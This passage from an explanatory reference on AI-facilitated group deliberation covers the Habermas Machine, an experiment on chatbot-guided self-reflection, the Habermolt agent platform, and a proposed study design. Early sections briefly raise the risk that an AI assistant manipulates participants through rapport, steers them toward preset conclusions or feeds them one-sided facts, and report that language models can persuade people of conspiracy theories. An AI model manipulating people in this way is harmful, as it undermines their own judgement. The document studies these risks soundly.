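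They warn that an assistant would have to be nearly as reliable as an expert, choose the most relevant facts and present them neutrally. It could overwhelm people, lead them to a conclusion somebody had chosen in advance, silence minority views unfairly or take over people's own judgement. One-to-one coaching carries an added risk of manipulation, because the AI builds a rapport with the person.

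Thomas Costello and colleagues found in 2024 that conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. In 2026, Costello and another team reported that language models can also convince people to believe such theories.

Keeping participants apart makes a biased assistant harder to notice, since nobody else sees each person's conversation. If it gave all five people the same one-sided selection of facts, their opinions would probably shift in the same direction, and group agreement would rise just as if they had persuaded one another. Organisers could reduce this risk by publishing the assistant's instructions and sources and having people on each side of the issue check them before a session.

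### An experiment on guided self-reflection

Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, draw a distinction close to that between aggregation and reflection. Their mirror criterion is that a tool should give citizens a picture of themselves that they recognise, and their reflective criterion is that people should consider what they want in light of plural and conflicting values. They review tools from opinion polls to the Habermas Machine and conclude that few ask participants to reflect on their position. They propose an "AI Reflector", which would draw out people's considered opinions in conversation and then summarise them for the group.

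Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested the conversation without the summary in a randomised experiment with 1,173 US participants in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed a policy in a text chat. The experiment did not use the Habermas Machine, and no AI took part in the discussion or wrote a statement for the participants.

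Everyone first read a short, neutral briefing on one of three policies and rated how much they agreed with the policy. The policies were ending federal funding for public broadcasters, letting police use live facial recognition in public, and requiring work, study or community service for Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. For the next seven minutes, participants in 128 groups talked with a chatbot, those in 132 groups answered written questions alone, and those in 131 groups watched an unrelated video. Everyone then took a survey, discussed the policy for ten minutes and took another survey.

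The written questions covered a person's view and the main reason for it, what they knew and what they were assuming, and how someone who disagreed might reason. The chatbot, which ran on Google's Gemma 4 model, had instructions to cover the same points in conversation. It could ask people to explain step by step how a policy would work and introduce one competing consideration, but not a series of objections. It was not allowed to persuade, praise or criticise people, or to try to make their views less extreme. It had to keep each reply to two or three sentences and use the last two minutes to sum up. If someone asked for a fact, it suggested a search they could do themselves.

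Li and colleagues had a language model score each message in the discussions using a version of the Discourse Quality Index. They report differences as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. Groups that used the chatbot scored higher than those that watched the video (*d* = 0.31) and those that answered written questions (*d* = 0.27). Both gaps remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. A *d* of 0.31 means that about 62% of the chatbot groups would score above the median video group. Answering the questions alone made no detectable difference (*d* = 0.05).

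The chatbot's advantage over the video was 0.38 in groups that started with people on both sides and 0.04 in the 88 one-sided groups. The estimate for one-sided groups is too imprecise to rule out a similar advantage there.

Before the discussion, chatbot users also said that they understood opposing reasons better than people in the other two conditions did (*d* = 0.16 and 0.17). They reported more empathy for opponents than people who had answered the written questions did (*d* = 0.15), but not significantly more than people who had watched the video. After the discussion, the differences in understanding were no longer significant, but the difference in empathy remained.

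The chatbot changed when people moved more than how far they moved in the end.

| | Chatbot | Written questions | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating of the policy during the seven minutes | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Moved between for, neutral and against in that time | 13.8% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Average change over the whole session, on a seven-point scale | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

Li and colleagues take the similar totals as a sign that the chatbot didn't systematically steer people. The totals are reassuring about the size of the changes, and the researchers also found no difference in direction between the conditions. But they tested only one carefully instructed chatbot, on three policies.

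Two of the published conversations show what guided reflection can look like. One participant thought that people who receive government help should contribute to society, and later remarked that health is the source of wealth. The chatbot asked how those two ideas fitted together. The participant replied that the reasoning seemed circular, because people can't work without health. In the discussion, this person said that the work requirement might unfairly hurt people who were ill, and their support for it fell slightly. Another participant strongly opposed facial recognition throughout, but went into the discussion acknowledging that it could help to find criminals and missing people, which a rating alone would not have shown. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, so we can't infer from them how common such conversations were.

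### Limits of the experiment

The same Gemma model ran the chatbot and scored the discussions for quality, so it might have given higher scores to a style that it had encouraged. Scores from a second Google model agreed closely with Gemma's at group level (a correlation of 0.88). This makes a bias specific to Gemma less likely, but both models could share a bias. Three human raters also scored each of 108 messages. Their total scores correlated with Gemma's at 0.70, but their scores for respect for groups correlated at only 0.05.

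It is also unclear which part of the discussion improved. Li and colleagues suggest that participants gave better justifications, made more effort to build consensus and showed more respect for counterarguments. But they compared three conditions on seven components, and only one of the 21 comparisons had a *p*-value below 0.05, which is about as many as we would expect by chance.

The experiment's evidence on understanding is weaker still, because participants rated themselves. Nobody tested what they knew about the policy or asked their opponents whether participants could describe the opposing reasons fairly. The last survey came straight after the discussion, so the experiment can't show whether any effects lasted. Chatbot users were also more likely to look up outside information, which may account for some of the benefit.

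Another limit is that everyone in a group had the same preparation. In a real consultation, some people would skip it, and Li and colleagues don't know whether one well-prepared person would improve a discussion for the others.

### Would it help in the Habermas Machine?

The main result has no direct counterpart in the Habermas Machine, whose participants don't discuss the issue with each other. The closest match is the survey taken before the discussion, because by then people had only read, thought and written. The effects in that survey were small.

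Li and colleagues suspect, however, that the differences faded because the discussion let everyone else catch up. If so, a chatbot's benefits might last longer or matter more in the Habermas Machine.

The written-questions condition also gives reason to doubt that the current design helps participants reflect by having them write on their own. Participants in that condition spent seven minutes setting out their views alone, much like the five minutes Habermas Machine participants spend. Their discussions were no better than those of people who had watched a video, and their positions were slightly more extreme before the discussion began (*d* = 0.14). They also felt they understood the policy less well. This may have been a useful correction to overconfidence, but people who admitted a gap in their knowledge didn't go on to contribute better arguments.

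Researchers could easily give a random half of Habermas Machine participants seven minutes with the chatbot before they write their opinions, give the other half an unrelated task, and then compare the reasons in the two groups' opinions and critiques. If chatbot users conceded more points to the other side, the machine would also have better material to pass on in the group statement.

### Statements that show where their reasons came from

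Reflection could also depend on how a group statement presents its reasons. A reader can't tell whether a proposal came from another participant or from the model, as with the suggestion about driver education in the 2022 system. Zaghouani proposes a design for showing where each clause came from. Software would divide a statement into clauses and compare each one with participants' contributions. It would then remove the contribution that was the likely source of a clause, generate the statement again and check whether the clause changed. Participants could challenge clauses that misrepresented them, normally up to three times a round, and people rather than the AI would have the final say.

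Zaghouani would also change what the system selects for:

score = α × endorsement + β × coverage + γ × diversity − δ × erasure

Coverage is how well a statement represents the main clusters of opinion, diversity is how well it represents minority clusters, and erasure is a penalty for leaving out important critiques. The four weights set the balance between them, and participants' representatives would help agree limits on the weights beforehand. Each statement would include a line naming an unresolved conflict of values in the group.

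The three added measures might help people reconsider, because a statement could score well for including an unwelcome reason even if that lowered endorsement. A reader learns more from a statement that the group is torn between giving young people a voice and protecting them from political pressure than from a bland compromise. But the measures rely on how similar two texts are in meaning, so a statement could score well by mentioning pollution without presenting it as an argument for lower speed limits. Showing sources could also reveal how many people held a view, which would make conformity easier.

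### Sending an AI representative

People do much less on Habermolt, the platform where AI agents write and rank statements for their users. Low and colleagues designed each agent to interview its user and keep notes on the answers. At intervals the user chooses, the agent looks through the open deliberations and joins those it judges its notes cover well enough. It writes an opinion from those notes and takes part without the user present. If a user sends the agent to a particular deliberation, it first interviews them about that topic.

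The platform has no fixed rounds. When someone adds a candidate statement, the platform places it in the middle of every existing agent's ranking, where it stays until the agent next reviews it. It then uses the Schulze method to find the current winner. Users can edit their agent's notes, opinions, rankings and statements at any time. A weekly email points them to their agent's action most likely to have misrepresented them.

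Low and colleagues tested how well this works using data from the platform, which had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. To see whether agents expressed distinctive views, they measured how similar in meaning the opinions in each deliberation were, with 1 meaning identical. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone had an average similarity of 0.745. Those that followed an interview on the topic were more varied, averaging 0.649. This result is tentative because only 33 of the opinions compared followed an interview, against 766 written from notes alone. Longer notes didn't make opinions more distinctive.

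Only eight of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion on the platform had ever revised one. An edit doesn't show whether the person was correcting the agent or had changed their mind. Low and colleagues suggest asking users which it was, which would be an easy improvement and would give researchers some evidence of reflection.

Habermolt gives people less occasion to reconsider than the Habermas Machine does. A Habermas Machine participant has to read several statements, compare them and comment on one, while a Habermolt user may never open the deliberation. Habermolt's best opportunity for reflection is the topic interview, especially if the agent raises contradictions with what the person said before, as Low and colleagues propose. Even a weekly email gives some chance to reflect to someone who would otherwise take no part. But Low and colleagues acknowledge that agents now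 do most of the work that might have changed people's preferences, and they leave open whether the platform can change its users' minds.

Low and colleagues also describe related research on "digital representatives", which Daniel Jarrett and several others from the Habermas Machine team published in 2025. In this work, a representative is faithful if the group reaches the same outcome with it as it would have with the person. That is a good standard for aggregation, but it can't require the person to learn anything, because a representative that meets it makes the person's presence unnecessary.

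### A proposed experiment

The following design is this reference's own proposal. It would separate the effect of writing a critique from the effect of reading a text as the group's own, which the 2024 experiments did not do.

Groups of five would write opinions as usual, and the system would produce one statement for each group. Since participants never interact, researchers could randomly assign each member of a group to a different condition. Four of the five members would read the same reasons.

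| | Writes a critique of the text | Writes about an unrelated subject |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the text as the group's statement | Person 1 | Person 2 |
| Reads a text of equal length without the group label | Person 3 | Person 4 |

For the version without the label, an editor would replace phrases such as "most of us think" with "one view is", keeping the reasons and the length. The fifth person would read and write about something else, to show how much answers change on their own. Nobody would see a revised statement before the final survey, because critique writers might then change their minds from reading a better text rather than from writing a critique.

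Beforehand, participants would only write their opinion and rate the position statement. Li and colleagues kept their first survey equally short because further questions might have prompted reflection. Straight after the session, and again about six weeks later, everyone would:

- rate the position statement again and say what, if anything, had changed their mind;
- write the strongest reasons they could think of on each side, for people on that side to judge for fairness;
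- take a short factual quiz that included any false claims in the text.

Coders who didn't know each person's condition would compare the later reasons with the original opinion. These are the results to look for:

| Result | Claim it would support |
|---|---|
| With or without the label, readers give better reasons and know more than the fifth person | Reading the reasons helps people reflect |
| Only people who saw the label move towards the group, and their reasons and knowledge are no better | The group's text produces conformity |
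| Critique writers describe both sides more fairly | Writing a critique helps people reflect |
| Critique writers give more reasons for their own side and fewer for the other | Writing a critique entrenches people |
| People endorse the text, but their opinions, reasons and knowledge match the fifth person's | The statement improves aggregation only |

If an improvement in reasons or knowledge disappeared after six weeks, the experiment would support only a claim about short-term reflection.

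The label might also help, because people may read a text more carefully if they think it represents their views. In that case, their reasons should improve along with any change in opinion. Some people who read the unlabeled version might guess where it came from, so the final survey should include a question about this.

The experiment would need roughly 350 groups, as many as in the main task cohorts, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.15, about the size of the chatbot's effect on empathy. If three in ten people didn't return for the follow-up, it would need about 500 groups. Testing whether critiques work differently with and without the label would take about four times as many people for an effect of the same size.

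If critiques turned out to entrench people in their views, the organisers could change only the task. They could ask each participant for the best point in the text that they hadn't considered, and then run the same comparison again.
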